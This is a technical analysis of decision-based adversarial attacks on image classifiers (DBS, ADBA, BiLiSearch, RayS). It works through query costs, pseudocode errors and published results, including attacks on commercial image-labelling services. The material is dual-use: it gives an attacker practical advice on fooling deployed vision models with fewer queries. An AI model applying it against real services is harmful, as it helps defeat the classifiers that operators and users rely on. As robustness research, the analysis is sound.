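We can check this solution by replacing T(j) with 2j throughout the sum, which gives m·2ᵐ. This total is 2m too high, because T(1) is 0 rather than 2 and there are m ways for exactly one candidate to succeed. The case in which no candidate succeeds adds T(m), which is also 2m, so the two corrections cancel. The bracket therefore equals m·2ᵐ, and T(m) = m + m = 2m. The solution is unique because the equation determines each T(m) from the values for smaller m.

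Each round removes about half of the remaining candidates, so successive rounds take roughly m, m/2, m/4, ... tests, which add up to about 2m. This averages two tests per candidate, regardless of the number of candidates.

A similar recursion gives the expected number of rounds, which is about 2.7 for four candidates and 7 for a hundred. For a long list of m candidates, it is close to log₂(m) + ½.

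If the distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the midpoint of the interval is always the median and the result is exact. Four candidates then take eight queries on average. The example took 19 queries because its distances are bunched near the bottom of the range.

### Rounds that everyone passes

Starting directions that work well have small boundary distances, and this makes the early rounds useless for choosing among them. If all the distances are below 0.125, every candidate succeeds at 0.5, at 0.25 and at 0.125. Each of these rounds takes a query per candidate and drops nobody. With s such rounds at the start, and distances spread evenly over the interval that remains, the expected cost of isolating the best of K candidates is

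(s + 2) · K

For s = 3, selection takes 20 queries with four candidates and 500 with a hundred. Better candidates take more queries to select from, because the attacker halves the interval more times before any candidate fails.

The attacker can avoid this by starting at a lower magnitude. If the attacker in the example tests at 0.125 first, A, B and C succeed and D fails. The rounds at 0.0625, 0.09375 and 0.078125 then proceed as before, and the total falls from 19 queries to 12. If every candidate fails at the first magnitude, the attacker can raise l to that value and continue upward, so a bad guess adds about one round. The typical starting distance on earlier images would be a reasonable guide for choosing the first magnitude.

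Liu and colleagues report that DBS takes about 15 queries per image on standard models and about 25 on adversarially trained ones, but they do not list the block sizes it compares. The formula above gives 15 queries for three block sizes and three wasted rounds, and 20 for four block sizes, so the reported figure is about what one would expect.

The higher figure for adversarially trained models is harder to explain. These models are harder to fool at the same limit, so their boundary distances are presumably larger, which should mean fewer wasted rounds. Perhaps the candidates' distances are closer together on these models, so more rounds pass before any candidate fails.

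DBS takes the most queries when the candidates' distances are close to one another. If four candidates' distances all lie within 0.001 of one another, the attacker may query all four in each of ten rounds, for a total of 40 queries, the same as four separate searches. DBS never takes more queries than separate searches for the same precision, because it tests each candidate at most once per round. The attacker also gains the least from choosing well in this case, since any of the four would do.

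### Shared tests against one-by-one tests

The table shows how many queries an attacker needs to find the best candidate and its distance to within 0.001, either with shared tests or by testing candidates one by one before searching. The figures for one-by-one testing include ten queries for each search.

| Candidates | One by one | Shared, distances between 0 and 1 | Shared, distances between 0 and 0.125 |
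|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 15 | 24 |
| 10 | 38 | 26 | 53 |
| 100 | 151 | 203 | about 500 |

When distances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, shared testing uses fewer queries than one-by-one testing for up to about 36 candidates. If three rounds are wasted, the two methods use the same number of queries for four candidates. One-by-one testing can also use slightly fewer queries than the table shows if each later search starts from the best distance found so far instead of from 1. Shared testing is therefore a good choice for a few candidates if the attacker starts at a sensible magnitude. Otherwise, it has no clear advantage in queries.

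For long lists, one-by-one testing uses fewer queries per candidate because it soon reaches a small magnitude, where nearly every candidate fails after one query. DBS tests at magnitudes that about half of the remaining candidates pass, so a candidate takes two queries on average, and more if the early rounds eliminate no candidates.

Shared tests can take fewer queries than halving from the start if the first magnitude eliminates most candidates. Suppose an attacker has a hundred candidates with distances spread evenly from 0 to 1 and first tests them all at 0.05. About five will pass, and isolating the best of them takes about ten more queries. Including the 0.6% chance that none pass, the expected total is about 111 queries, compared with 200 for halving from the start. The attacker needs to know roughly how the distances are distributed to pick such a magnitude, and a guess that is much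 too low uses a hundred queries without eliminating any candidates.

The order of the candidates doesn't change the number of queries that shared tests take. In the example, DBS takes 23 queries to choose and measure A in any order. One-by-one testing takes between 13 and 36 depending on the order, even when its later searches start from the best distance so far. A number of queries that doesn't depend on the order is easier to plan for when an attacker has a tight query budget and no good guess about which direction is best.

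### Fewer rounds of waiting

Within a round of DBS, no query depends on the answer to another, so the attacker can send them all together. Liu and colleagues call this a parallel evaluation strategy and describe it as the algorithm's key innovation. Sending queries together saves time, but the service still receives one image per candidate, and the algorithm counts each one as a query. DBS saves queries by dropping candidates early.

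DBS can be much faster than one-by-one testing. It reaches a precision of 0.001 in ten rounds, whether there are four candidates or a hundred. One-by-one testing takes an average of 151 queries for a hundred candidates, and each query must wait for the previous answer. If the service takes half a second to reply and accepts a hundred images at once, DBS takes five seconds and one-by-one testing takes about 75. Separate boundary searches run in parallel would also finish in ten rounds, but would use 1,000 queries.

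An attacker can speed up one-by-one testing by sending candidates in groups, all at the current best distance. The tests may rule out fewer candidates, because a candidate that passes no longer lowers the distance for the rest of its group. Several candidates may pass together, and the attacker then has to compare them. With groups of ten, a hundred candidates need about ten rounds of tests, plus the searches on those that pass.

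## Comparing two directions: which magnitude to test next

Testing all candidates at one magnitude works only if the attacker has all of them at the start. An attack such as RayS, which generates candidates as it goes, never has a long list, but it could easily generate two at a time. ADBA (Approximation Decision Boundary Approach), by Wang and colleagues, compares such pairs. The attacker looks for a magnitude between the two directions' boundary distances, without measuring either distance.

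### How ADBA compares a pair

ADBA flips blocks of signs, as RayS does, but it flips two neighbouring blocks separately and compares the results. It starts from the all +1 direction with r_best set to 1, and assumes without a query that this direction works at that magnitude. The attacker then repeats these steps:

1. Flip one block of the best direction to get d₁, and flip the next block instead to get d₂.
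2. Query both at r_best. If both fail, keep the old best direction and move on to the next two blocks.
3. If both succeed, query both again at the midpoint between 0 and r_best. Keep halving the remaining interval, moving down when both succeed and up when both fail.
4. As soon as exactly one of them succeeds, which may happen on the first test, make it the best direction and set r_best to the magnitude of that test.

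The first pair flips the two halves of the image, and the blocks then shrink as in RayS. The attack ends when r_best falls to ε or the queries run out. If the interval shrinks below a set tolerance before the two directions give different results, the attacker takes d₁.

The earlier example had four directions with boundary distances of 0.07 (A), 0.09 (B), 0.11 (C) and 0.36 (D). Suppose the first pair of flips produces A and D, and the second pair produces B and C.

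| Pair | Magnitude | Succeed | Consequence | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | 1 | both | go down | 2 |
| A, D | 0.5 | both | go down | 4 |
| A, D | 0.25 | A | A is the best, r_best = 0.25 | 6 |
| B, C | 0.25 | both | go down | 8 |
| B, C | 0.125 | both | go down | 10 |
| B, C | 0.0625 | neither | go up | 12 |
| B, C | 0.09375 | B | B is the best, r_best = 0.09375 | 14 |

The attacker uses 14 queries, compared with 19 for DBS on the same four directions, but ends up with B instead of A. After the first comparison, the attacker knows only that A works at 0.25, although A's boundary distance is 0.07. B therefore only has to beat 0.25 to replace A. RayS avoids this error on monotone rays because it measures the boundary distance of each new best direction before testing the next candidate against it.

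Wang and colleagues acknowledge that r_best is only an upper limit on the best direction's distance. They tried a version of ADBA that also compares the winner of each pair with the old best direction. Across six models, it needed 7% to 18% more queries on average, and its success rate was the same on one model and up to 0.8 percentage points lower on the others. They explain that the extra comparisons use many queries early in the attack and improve the direction very little. If the attacker replaces a good direction with a slightly worse one, repairing the mistake through later flips therefore seems to take fewer queries than preventing it.

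A loose r_best can also cause the attacker to miss a success. If the perturbation limit is 0.08, A already meets it after six queries, and one more query, on A at 0.08, would have ended the attack. ADBA does not include this test, so the attacker replaces A with B, which does not meet the limit. In general, r_best falls only when both flips succeed at the old value. If only one succeeds, the attacker gets a new direction but no smaller magnitude.

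The stopping rule also needs a target limit. *AIRRI* (2026), which uses ADBA to attack systems that read text from images, notes that the attack keeps refining the perturbation size and, without early stopping, can exhaust the query budget.

Pairing also makes the attacker discard the losing flip, even if it would have helped. Suppose the boundary is flat and the best direction reaches it at 0.100. Flipping one block reduces the distance to 0.075, flipping its neighbour reduces it to 0.080, and flipping both reduces it to 0.063. RayS would keep the first flip, try the second on top of it, and reach 0.063. ADBA keeps only the first and moves on to other blocks, so it can recover the second flip only in pieces, after reaching smaller blocks.

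### An error in the pseudocode

Wang and colleagues describe the search correctly in their text. If both directions succeed at r_best and both fail at half of it, the next test is at three quarters of r_best. But after each round, their pseudocode sets the new magnitude to the midpoint of the interval and then moves one end of the interval to that magnitude, which the attacker has not tested yet. The version published at AAAI 2025 still has these lines in the same order.

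The mistake is harmless as long as both directions keep succeeding. When B and C are compared, both succeed at 0.125, and the pseudocode sets both the next magnitude and the upper end of the interval to 0.0625. Both directions then fail at 0.0625, so both distances are larger than that, but the upper end never rises again. The attacker tests 0.031, 0.047, 0.055 and 0.059, and both directions fail at all four. With a tolerance of 0.002, the loop then ends and returns B with a magnitude of about 0.061, which is too small for B to succeed.

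The fix is to first move the end of the interval to the magnitude just tested, then calculate the midpoint. The table above uses this order. The experiments presumably did too, since the printed version would sometimes report success for images that the model still classifies correctly.

### Why the median is the best magnitude to test

A test separates two directions when exactly one of them succeeds. Suppose the attacker knows that both boundary distances lie in some interval. Let a be the probability that a direction succeeds at the magnitude tested, and b = 1 − a the probability that it fails. If the two distances are independent and follow the same distribution, then

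- both succeed with probability a²,
- both fail with probability b²,
- exactly one succeeds with probability 2ab.

Substituting 1 − a for b gives

2ab = ½ − 2(a − ½)²

The probability that the test separates the pair is largest when a = ½, so the attacker should test at the median of the distribution within the interval. Each of the two distances is then equally likely to be smaller or larger than the tested magnitude, so the test separates the pair with probability ½.

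If the test does not separate them, both distances lie on the same side of the median, in a shorter interval. They are still independent and still follow the same distribution, now restricted to that interval, so a test at its median again has an even chance. The expected number of rounds is

1·½ + 2·¼ + 3·⅛ + … = 2

Each round takes two queries, so separating a pair takes four on average. This matches the 2m queries DBS needs for m candidates under the same assumptions.

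The attacker does not need to know the median precisely. The next table shows the expected number of queries if a is the same in every round.

| Chance that a direction succeeds (a) | Chance that the test separates the pair | Expected queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 4.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 4.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 11.1 |

The values for 0.6 to 0.9 mirror these. A moderately wrong guess adds less than one query, but a test that almost all directions pass, or almost all fail, is nearly useless for choosing between them.

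### The distribution in ADBA-md

Plain ADBA tests the midpoint of the interval, which is the median only if distances spread evenly across it. Wang and colleagues therefore made a second version, ADBA-md, that estimates the median from data they collected beforehand. They ran the block-flipping attack on 100 ImageNet photographs against ResNet-50, measured every boundary distance with a full search, and divided each by the r_best of the moment. To the distances that fell between 0 and r_best they fitted the curve

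ρ(r) = 0.0313 / ( |1.134 − r/r_best|^3.066 + 0.168 )

where ρ(r) is the relative frequency of the distance r. The curve is almost ten times as high at r_best as at 0. This makes sense, because flipping one block usually changes the distance only a little, so most improvements are small.

The median, found by integrating the curve, is about 0.73·r_best. If both directions succeed there, the next test is at about 0.53·r_best, and if both fail, it is at about 0.88·r_best. Plain ADBA tests at half of r_best, which is too low because each direction would succeed with a probability of only 23%, and the test would separate the pair 35% of the time instead of 50%. Later midpoints are closer to the median, so the overall difference in queries is small. By this curve, once both directions have succeeded at r_best, plain ADBA needs about 4.7 more queries on average and ADBA-md needs four.

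Wang and colleagues use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two samples are, to support the assumption that both distances follow the same distribution. They obtained a p-value below 0.000001 and took it to mean that the distributions are the same. But a p-value that small is evidence that the distributions differ, because samples this different would almost never come from a single distribution. The difference may still be too small to matter, since the test detects tiny differences when given enough data, and Wang and colleagues describe the two histograms as highly similar.

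Independence is a separate assumption, and the test doesn't address it. Wang and colleagues say that they adopt it because estimating the dependence would take extra queries. Let φ be the correlation between the outcomes of the two queries, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The chance of separating the pair then becomes

2ab·(1 − φ)

If φ is 0.5 in every round, a test at the median separates the pair a quarter of the time, and the expected number of queries doubles to eight.

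Some positive correlation is likely when r_best is well above the true distance of the best direction, because small flips then leave both candidates close to that distance, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The fitted curve does not capture this, because Wang and colleagues measured r_best precisely when they collected the data, whereas in ADBA it is often loose.

At the start of an attack, when r_best is 1, ADBA-md tests A and D at 1, 0.73, 0.53 and 0.35, where D fails. Plain ADBA separates them one round earlier, at 0.25, and ends with a smaller r_best. ADBA-md's curve should suit later comparisons better, once r_best is close to the true distance.

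### What the experiments measured

Wang and colleagues attacked six ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 correctly classified photographs for each, a perturbation limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The table gives the mean number of queries in successful attacks and, for their own methods, the mean number of queries per comparison of two flips.

| Model | RayS | ADBA | ADBA-md | ADBA, per comparison | ADBA-md, per comparison |
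|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 470 | 237 | 198 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 1,244 | 769 | 686 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Inception-V3 | 672 | 461 | 418 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| ViT-B-32 | 1,005 | 768 | 652 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 734 | 486 | 458 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 670 | 428 | 343 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

All three attacks succeeded on at least 97.9% of the images for every model, so their mean query counts cover nearly the same images. On average, ADBA used 50% to 76% as many queries as RayS, and ADBA-md used 42% to 65% as many. Their medians were about half those of RayS. On ResNet-50, for example, the median was 721 queries for RayS, 339 for ADBA and 273 for ADBA-md. When limited to 1,000 queries per image, both versions of ADBA succeeded on about 90% of images and RayS on about 80%.

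In the AAAI version, Wang and colleagues changed the tolerance and some of these averages. ADBA's mean on ResNet-50 rose to 794, while its means on Inception-V3, ViT-B-32 and EfficientNet-B0 fell to 449, 694 and 361. The order of the three attacks did not change on any model. The per-comparison figures are unchanged from the preprint, so they no longer match the revised totals.

RayS needed far more queries here than in the original experiment by Chen and Gu, who reported a mean of 574 on ResNet-50 with the same limit and budget. A likely reason is that Wang and colleagues attacked newer trained weights for that network. Their comparison of the attacks is still fair, but ADBA's 769 queries are not comparable with Chen and Gu's 574.

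Wang and colleagues write that ADBA cuts the number of queries by a factor of about 2.5, from ten for one full boundary search to four for one pairwise comparison. The saving over a whole attack is smaller because RayS runs a boundary search only when a candidate improves on the current best direction. In the table, the factor is between 1.3 and 2.0 for ADBA and between 1.5 and 2.4 for ADBA-md.

### Do the averages confirm the figure of four?

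ADBA-md's averages of 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison include comparisons that end before the median is used, although Wang and colleagues present the averages as a close match for the predicted four. The attacker always tests both flips at r_best first. If exactly one succeeds, the comparison ends after those two queries. It also ends there if both fail, without showing which flip is better.

The prediction of four more queries applies only after both flips have succeeded at r_best. The first test takes two queries, so these longer comparisons should take six in total. If they do, and all the others take two, an average of 3.5 means that about three in eight comparisons continued past the first test. But the average would also be 3.5 if only a quarter continued and each took eight queries. Testing the prediction would require the average for the longer comparisons alone.

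ADBA-md also saves more queries than the fitted curve predicts. Estimating the median should, according to the curve, save about 0.7 queries in each comparison that continues past the first test and none in the rest. The measured saving is 0.9 to 1.1 queries averaged over all comparisons. Either plain halving does worse than the curve implies, or fewer of ADBA-md's comparisons continue past the first test.

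ADBA-md needed between 1% and 18% more comparisons than ADBA to reach the perturbation limit. Its first test after r_best is at 0.73·r_best instead of 0.5·r_best, so a comparison that ends there lowers r_best by 27% instead of 50%. But each comparison took fewer queries on average, and ADBA-md used between 6% and 20% fewer queries overall.

The exact shape of the curve seems to matter little. Wang and colleagues reused the ResNet-50 curve, without refitting it, on small networks that classify CIFAR-10 images and MNIST handwritten digits. The mean number of queries fell from 607 with ADBA to 482 with ADBA-md on CIFAR-10, and from 601 to 505 on MNIST. This is to be expected, because small errors near the median have little effect on the formula's result.

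### A second comparison of ADBA with RayS

Liu and colleagues ran both RayS and ADBA on 200 ImageNet images per test, with the same perturbation limit of 0.05. On ResNet-50, ADBA's advantage was largest at small query budgets. With 100 queries, ADBA succeeded on 49.5% of images and RayS on 25.0%. With 1,000 queries, the success rates were 93.5% and 89.5%. With 5,000 queries, both attacks succeeded on every image, so their query counts are directly comparable. ADBA used a mean of 249 queries and RayS used 522.

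ADBA's advantage over RayS in success rate disappeared on adversarially trained models, which are trained on adversarial examples to resist them. With 1,000 queries, ADBA succeeded on 45.0% of ImageNet images and RayS on 44.5%; on CIFAR-10, ADBA succeeded on 20.0% and RayS on 20.5%. ADBA's successful attacks still took about a quarter fewer queries than RayS's, because ADBA needs fewer queries to compare two directions.

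### BiLiSearch

DPAttack, by Liu and colleagues, also compares two directions before it begins flipping signs. One is the frequency-based direction that won DBS. The other is a pattern of randomly coloured squares, restricted to low frequencies. Liu and colleagues include it because no single kind of starting direction is best against every defence. They call the comparison BiLiSearch because it combines binary search with line search, which here means moving down in small steps.

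The attacker already has a magnitude r from DBS, at which the frequency-based direction works. BiLiSearch then proceeds as follows:

1. Query both directions at r/2.
2. Keep halving the magnitude for a direction as long as it succeeds.
3. After a direction fails, go back up and approach its boundary from above, each time moving down by a fifth of the remaining interval.
4. Stop when a direction fails after one of these small steps, or after 16 queries, and choose the direction with the smaller magnitude.

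The steps are small because DBS has already reduced r considerably. Halving it again will often make both directions fail.

Suppose DBS chose A with r = 0.0781, and the coloured-square direction, E, has a boundary distance of 0.05. Each success lowers the upper end of that direction's interval, and each failure raises the lower end.

| Round | Magnitude | A (0.07) | E (0.05) | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
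| 1 | 0.0391 | fails | fails | small steps down from 0.0781 |
| 2 | 0.0703 | succeeds | succeeds | another small step |
| 3 | 0.0641 | fails | succeeds | stop and choose E |

The comparison takes six queries, and the attacker now knows that E works at 0.0641.

Both directions were tested at the same magnitude in every round of this run, as Liu and colleagues describe. Their pseudocode, however, gives each direction its own magnitude, interval and search mode. The difference matters as soon as one direction succeeds and the other fails. If E's distance were 0.03, E would succeed at 0.0391 while A failed, and two queries would be enough to choose E. Under the pseudocode, the attacker would go on to test A at 0.0703 and E at 0.0195 in the next round. When the magnitudes differ in this way, one success and one failure no longer show which direction is better. The run would end after six queries,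 and the last four would only lower the magnitude at which E is known to work from 0.0391 to 0.0352.

BiLiSearch takes about 13 queries per comparison instead of 20, by Liu and colleagues' count. That is still more than the six that the theory behind ADBA-md predicts for a pair that passes the first test. Part of the reason may be that BiLiSearch continues after the choice is clear, as when E's distance is 0.03. The small steps are also a poor way to choose between directions. They are meant to make success likely, but by the 2ab formula, a test that both directions will probably pass is as uninformative as one that both will probably fail.

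BiLiSearch runs once per image, and the rest of the attack starts from the magnitude it finds, so a lower magnitude has some value beyond showing which direction is better. An attacker who makes hundreds of comparisons, as in ADBA, has more reason to end each one as soon as the better direction is known.

### Keeping a direction that succeeded alone

After BiLiSearch, DPAttack improves the chosen direction by flipping groups of equal-sign runs in pairs, much as ADBA flips blocks. Liu and colleagues also change what happens when only one of the two flips succeeds at the current magnitude.

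When only one flip in a pair succeeds, ADBA immediately makes it the best direction. DPAttack also stores it in a history buffer. The next time a flip succeeds alone, DPAttack compares the new flip with the stored direction, lowering the magnitude until their results differ, and keeps the better one. If both flips in a pair succeed, the attacker compares them with each other as before.

Liu and colleagues say that the buffer preserves promising directions that ADBA would discard. ADBA keeps a flip that is the only one of its pair to succeed, but may soon replace it with a worse one. Suppose the current magnitude is 0.25 and the first pair of flips gives A and D. Only A succeeds, so ADBA makes it the best direction and leaves r_best at 0.25. If the next pair gives B and a direction with a distance of 0.30, only B succeeds, so B replaces A after two queries.

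With the buffer, the attacker compares B with A instead. Both succeed at 0.125, fail at 0.0625 and succeed at 0.09375, but only A succeeds at 0.078. The attacker uses eight more queries, keeps A, and lowers the magnitude from 0.25 to 0.078.

The buffer's extra comparison resembles the comparison with the old best direction that Wang and colleagues tried and rejected because it used more queries than it saved. The buffer is more selective, since it adds a comparison only when a flip succeeds alone, but in those cases the decision takes more than the usual two queries.

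An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a rough idea of whether the history rule helps. They started both DPAttack's search and ADBA's search from the all +1 direction, with a budget of 500 queries. That direction has no patches of opposite sign for DPAttack's grouping to follow, so the history rule should be the main difference between the searches. Both had success rates of 75.5% on ViT-B-32 and 45.0% on an adversarially trained WideResNet-50. The rule did not raise the success rate in this test, though it may still save queries in attacks that succeed either way.

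## Query budgets and iteration caps

If two directions have boundary distances only 0.00001 apart, querying at almost any magnitude gives the same answer for both, so the attacker can use many queries without learning which is better. Attacks therefore limit the number of queries or iterations in a comparison, at the risk of choosing the worse direction.

### Four separate limits

The total query budget covers every query the attacker sends about one image. Wang and colleagues allow 10,000 queries, while Liu and colleagues run DPAttack at many budgets, the smallest of them five queries. Within that total, the selection stage can have a smaller budget of its own, Q_max, which leaves queries for improving the chosen direction. GuidedRay also sets a budget for its starting stage. The iteration cap, k_max, limits the number of comparison rounds, however many queries each round takes. A comparison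 ends once the interval of magnitudes still in question is narrower than the search tolerance, τ.

DBS, the shared-magnitude test in DPAttack, has a query budget (Q_max) and an iteration cap (k_max) but no tolerance. Liu and colleagues introduce the cap to handle candidates whose distances are nearly identical, but they do not state a value for either limit. They set a budget of 16 queries, or eight rounds of two, for BiLiSearch, which then compares two kinds of starting direction. ADBA has a tolerance of 0.002 and no separate cap.

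A tolerance also caps the number of rounds, because each round halves the interval. An interval of length 1 falls below 0.002 after nine halvings, so ADBA's first comparison takes at most 20 queries, including the two at r_best. Once r_best has fallen to 0.1, six halvings are enough, and the maximum falls to 14 queries. A fixed cap would allow the same number of rounds throughout the attack, and precision would become finer as r_best falls.

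Very fine tolerances are pointless against a service that accepts only ordinary image files. These files usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so a value can change only in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039. Halving the range from 0 to 1 eight times is enough to distinguish every magnitude the attacker can send.

DBS checks its limits only between rounds. The attacker queries every surviving candidate in each round, so the total can exceed Q_max by up to one less than the number of survivors. With the four directions of the running example and a Q_max of 10, an attacker would use eight queries in the first two rounds, start a third with three candidates, and finish at 11. The possible excess grows with the number of candidates. If there are 100 and all of them pass the first round, the attacker makes 200 queries in two rounds, even with a Q_max of 150.

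An attacker with a strict budget should therefore check before each round whether enough queries remain to test every surviving candidate. If too few remain, a partial round still has some use, because a candidate that succeeds at the new, lower magnitude is a better choice than one the attacker has not tested at that magnitude.

### What a cap costs

After k rounds of halving, the ends l and h of the DBS interval are 2^−k apart. If at least one candidate has succeeded in some round, every survivor succeeded at h and, unless l is still 0, failed at l. If the rays are also monotone, all the surviving distances lie between l and h, so any two differ by less than 2^−k. The boundary distance of a randomly picked survivor therefore exceeds that of the best candidate by less than 2^−k.

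The bound fails if every test in every round failed, because some of the candidates may then not work at any magnitude.

The average loss from a random pick is much smaller than the bound. If two survivors have distances spread evenly over the interval, the average loss is a sixth of the interval's width. The next table shows the loss each cap would cause in the example, where A, B, C and D have distances of 0.07, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.36.

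| Cap | Survivors | Queries used | Bound on the loss | Largest actual loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 4 | 0.500 | 0.29 | 0.088 |
| 2 | A, B, C | 8 | 0.250 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 11 | 0.125 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| 4 | A, B, C | 14 | 0.063 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| 5 | A, B | 17 | 0.031 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| 6 | A | 19 | 0.016 | 0 | 0 |

A cap of 4 uses six more queries than a cap of 2 and leaves the same three candidates. The extra queries do lower the magnitude at which these candidates work, from 0.25 to 0.125, which helps if the next stage needs a smaller magnitude. With a cap of 5, the attacker picks between A and B at random after 17 queries, although two more queries would be enough to choose between them without guessing.

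How often does a cap leave the choice open? Suppose the distances are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Cut that range into 2^k equal cells. After k rounds, DBS has narrowed the interval to the cell that contains the best candidate, so the choice is still open if any other candidate falls in the same cell. With two candidates, the chance is exactly 2^−k, or about 3% after five rounds. With m candidates it is

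1 − (m/n) · Σ (j/n)^(m−1), with n = 2^k and j running from 0 to n − 1

For four candidates and five rounds, this gives about a 6% chance of a tie. When this chance is small, it is about m/2^(k+1), so doubling the number of candidates requires one more round to keep the chance the same. For a hundred candidates, a cap of 5 is much too low because the selection ends in a tie 86% of the time. A cap of 10 reduces this to about 5%.

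Ties are more common among good starting directions because they all pass the early rounds. If all four distances are below 0.125, a cap of 5 leaves only two useful rounds, and the chance of a tie rises from 6% to 44%. The loss is still below 0.031, but this bound is more than half of a perturbation limit of 0.05. Searching between 0 and 0.125 instead of between 0 and 1 makes all five rounds useful and lowers the bound to 0.004.

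### Stopping at the perturbation limit

Once any candidate direction fools the model with a change of size ε or less, the attack has succeeded. Comparing more candidates might reveal a smaller change, but this is useful only to someone who wants the smallest possible one, such as a researcher measuring robustness.

Halving from 1 is a slow way to reach a magnitude that can end the attack. With ε at 0.05, success at any of the first four magnitudes (0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625) leaves the attack unfinished, so the earliest it can end is at the fifth, 0.03125.

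Liu and colleagues' results show signs of this delay. With one fixed block size and a budget of five queries, DPAttack succeeded on 20.5% of images against ResNet-50, and the mean and median were both exactly five queries. Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services. On one of them, Imagga, the attack with a fixed block size took a median of four queries at a limit of 0.1, and the fourth magnitude is the first below 0.1. When DBS chose the block size, the medians on the four services were 15 to 17 queries at a limit of 0.1 and 21 to 23 at 0.05. Testing four candidates in each round would take 16 queries over four rounds and 20 over five. The pattern suggests that the program starts at 0.5 and stops as soon as a success falls within the limit, although the published pseudocode does not check the limit during DBS.

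If so, most of these queries were avoidable. A direction that succeeds at 0.03125 also succeeds at 0.05 if its ray is monotone, so testing all four candidates at ε first would have ended many attacks within four queries. If all four fail, the attacker has used only four queries and can continue upward from 0.05.

### Choosing a block size under small budgets

Liu and colleagues tested two versions of DPAttack, one that uses the same block size for every image and one that runs DBS on each image. The table gives their success rates against ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images, with a perturbation limit of 0.05.

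| Query budget | DPAttack, fixed block size | DPAttack with DBS | ADBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 37.0% | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.5% | 55.0% | 22.5% |
| 100 | 62.0% | 66.0% | 49.5% |
| 200 | 75.5% | 75.0% | 71.0% |
| 1,000 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 93.5% |

Very small query budgets leave no room for selecting a direction. DBS needs about 15 queries on a standard model, so a budget of ten runs out before the attacker has a direction. With a budget of 50, DBS uses almost a third of the queries on a standard model, but the benefit seems to make up for this. With a budget of 1,000, the share it uses is negligible.

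The differences between the two versions of DPAttack are too small to rank them on this model. With 200 images, a success rate has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, and the gap between the versions at 1,000 queries is four images. DPAttack's lead over ADBA is far larger at 20 and 50 queries. By 1,000 queries, the lead of the version with DBS has shrunk to eight images, about two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent.

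The rows may not all come from the same images either. On ObjectNet, a test set of everyday objects in unusual settings, the success rate of RayS fell from 96.5% to 95.5% when the budget rose from 30,000 to 40,000 queries. RayS makes no random choices, so extra queries on the same images could not have lowered its success rate, and the two runs must have differed in something besides the budget.

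The comparison gives the fixed block size an unfair advantage, because Liu and colleagues chose it after seeing which size had the highest average success rate across the budgets. An attacker facing an unknown model could not do this, so matching its performance counts in favor of DBS.

DBS does much better than the fixed size on some models. With 50 queries, DBS succeeded on 65.0% of images against RegNet-X-8GF, a convolutional network, compared with 35.5% for the fixed size. Against DeiT-B, a vision transformer, DBS succeeded on 18.5% and the fixed size on 8.0%. ConvNeXt-base, another convolutional network, is an exception. With 500 queries, DBS succeeded on 68.0% of images, the fixed size on 75.5% and ADBA on 72.5%. On the adversarially trained WideResNet-50, with 1,000 queries, DBS reached 48.5% and the fixed size 50.5%, which is again too close to tell which is better.

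When the budget is large enough for the attack to succeed on every image both with and without DBS, the average query counts can be compared directly, and they include the queries used for selection. DBS lowered the mean from 222 to 180 on ResNet-50 and from 155 to 145 on DenseNet-121. It made almost no difference on ViT-B-32 (346 without DBS and 349 with it) and raised the mean from 183 to 192 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Overall, choosing the block size for each image does about as well as knowing the best size in advance.

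### Comparing two kinds of starting direction

After DBS, BiLiSearch uses about 13 more queries to choose between the frequency-based direction and one made from coloured squares. Liu and colleagues tested the value of this step by leaving it out. The success rates below are for 500 queries, with the same search for improvements after each start.

| Starting direction | ViT-B-32 | Adversarially trained WideResNet-50 |
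|---|---|---|
| All +1 | 75.5% | 45.0% |
| Coloured squares only | 81.5% | 48.0% |
| Frequency-based only | 85.5% | 47.0% |
| Chosen by BiLiSearch | 85.5% | 50.5% |

On ViT-B-32, choosing between directions gained nothing over always using the frequency-based direction. On the adversarially trained model, it gained 3.5 percentage points over that direction and 2.5 over the coloured squares, or seven and five images out of 200. Liu and colleagues added the coloured squares for defended models like this one, but there is little evidence that the squares help.

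A second experiment covers 13 budgets per model. On ViT-B-32, always using the frequency-based direction instead of BiLiSearch changed the success rate by between −1.0 and +4.0 points. Both +4.0 results came at small budgets (100 and 200 queries), where saving 13 queries might matter. On a VGG-16 network for CIFAR-10, the same substitution never raised the success rate and lowered it by up to 3.5 points. Always using the coloured squares did worse, lowering the success rate by up to 7.5 points on ViT-B-32 and up to 16 on VGG-16.

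BiLiSearch is therefore probably most useful when the attacker doesn't know whether the frequency-based direction will do well. An attacker who already expects it to do well loses little by skipping the comparison, and may succeed more often that way when queries are scarce. In a test with 50 queries against an object detector, which locates objects in a picture as well as naming them, the frequency-based direction alone succeeded on 43.5% of images. The full attack succeeded on 39.5% with DBS and 35.5% with a fixed block size.

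The same ablations also give a reason for caution about choosing by starting distance at all. When Liu and colleagues replaced DPAttack's sign grouping with ADBA's fixed blocks, attacks on the adversarially trained model succeeded on 37.0% of images when they started from the directions chosen by BiLiSearch, compared with 45.0% from the plain all +1 direction. A likely reason is gain cancellation, since ADBA's blocks cut across the patches of a structured direction. The direction that starts closest to the boundary may therefore be harder to improve, and the attacker can't tell this from its boundary distance.

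### Why average query counts mislead

Most papers average queries over only the successful attacks, which makes an attack look more efficient if it fails on difficult images. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues on ResNet-50, HSJA and RayS took similar mean numbers of queries (1,220 and 1,244), but HSJA succeeded on 12.7% of the images and RayS on 98.8%.

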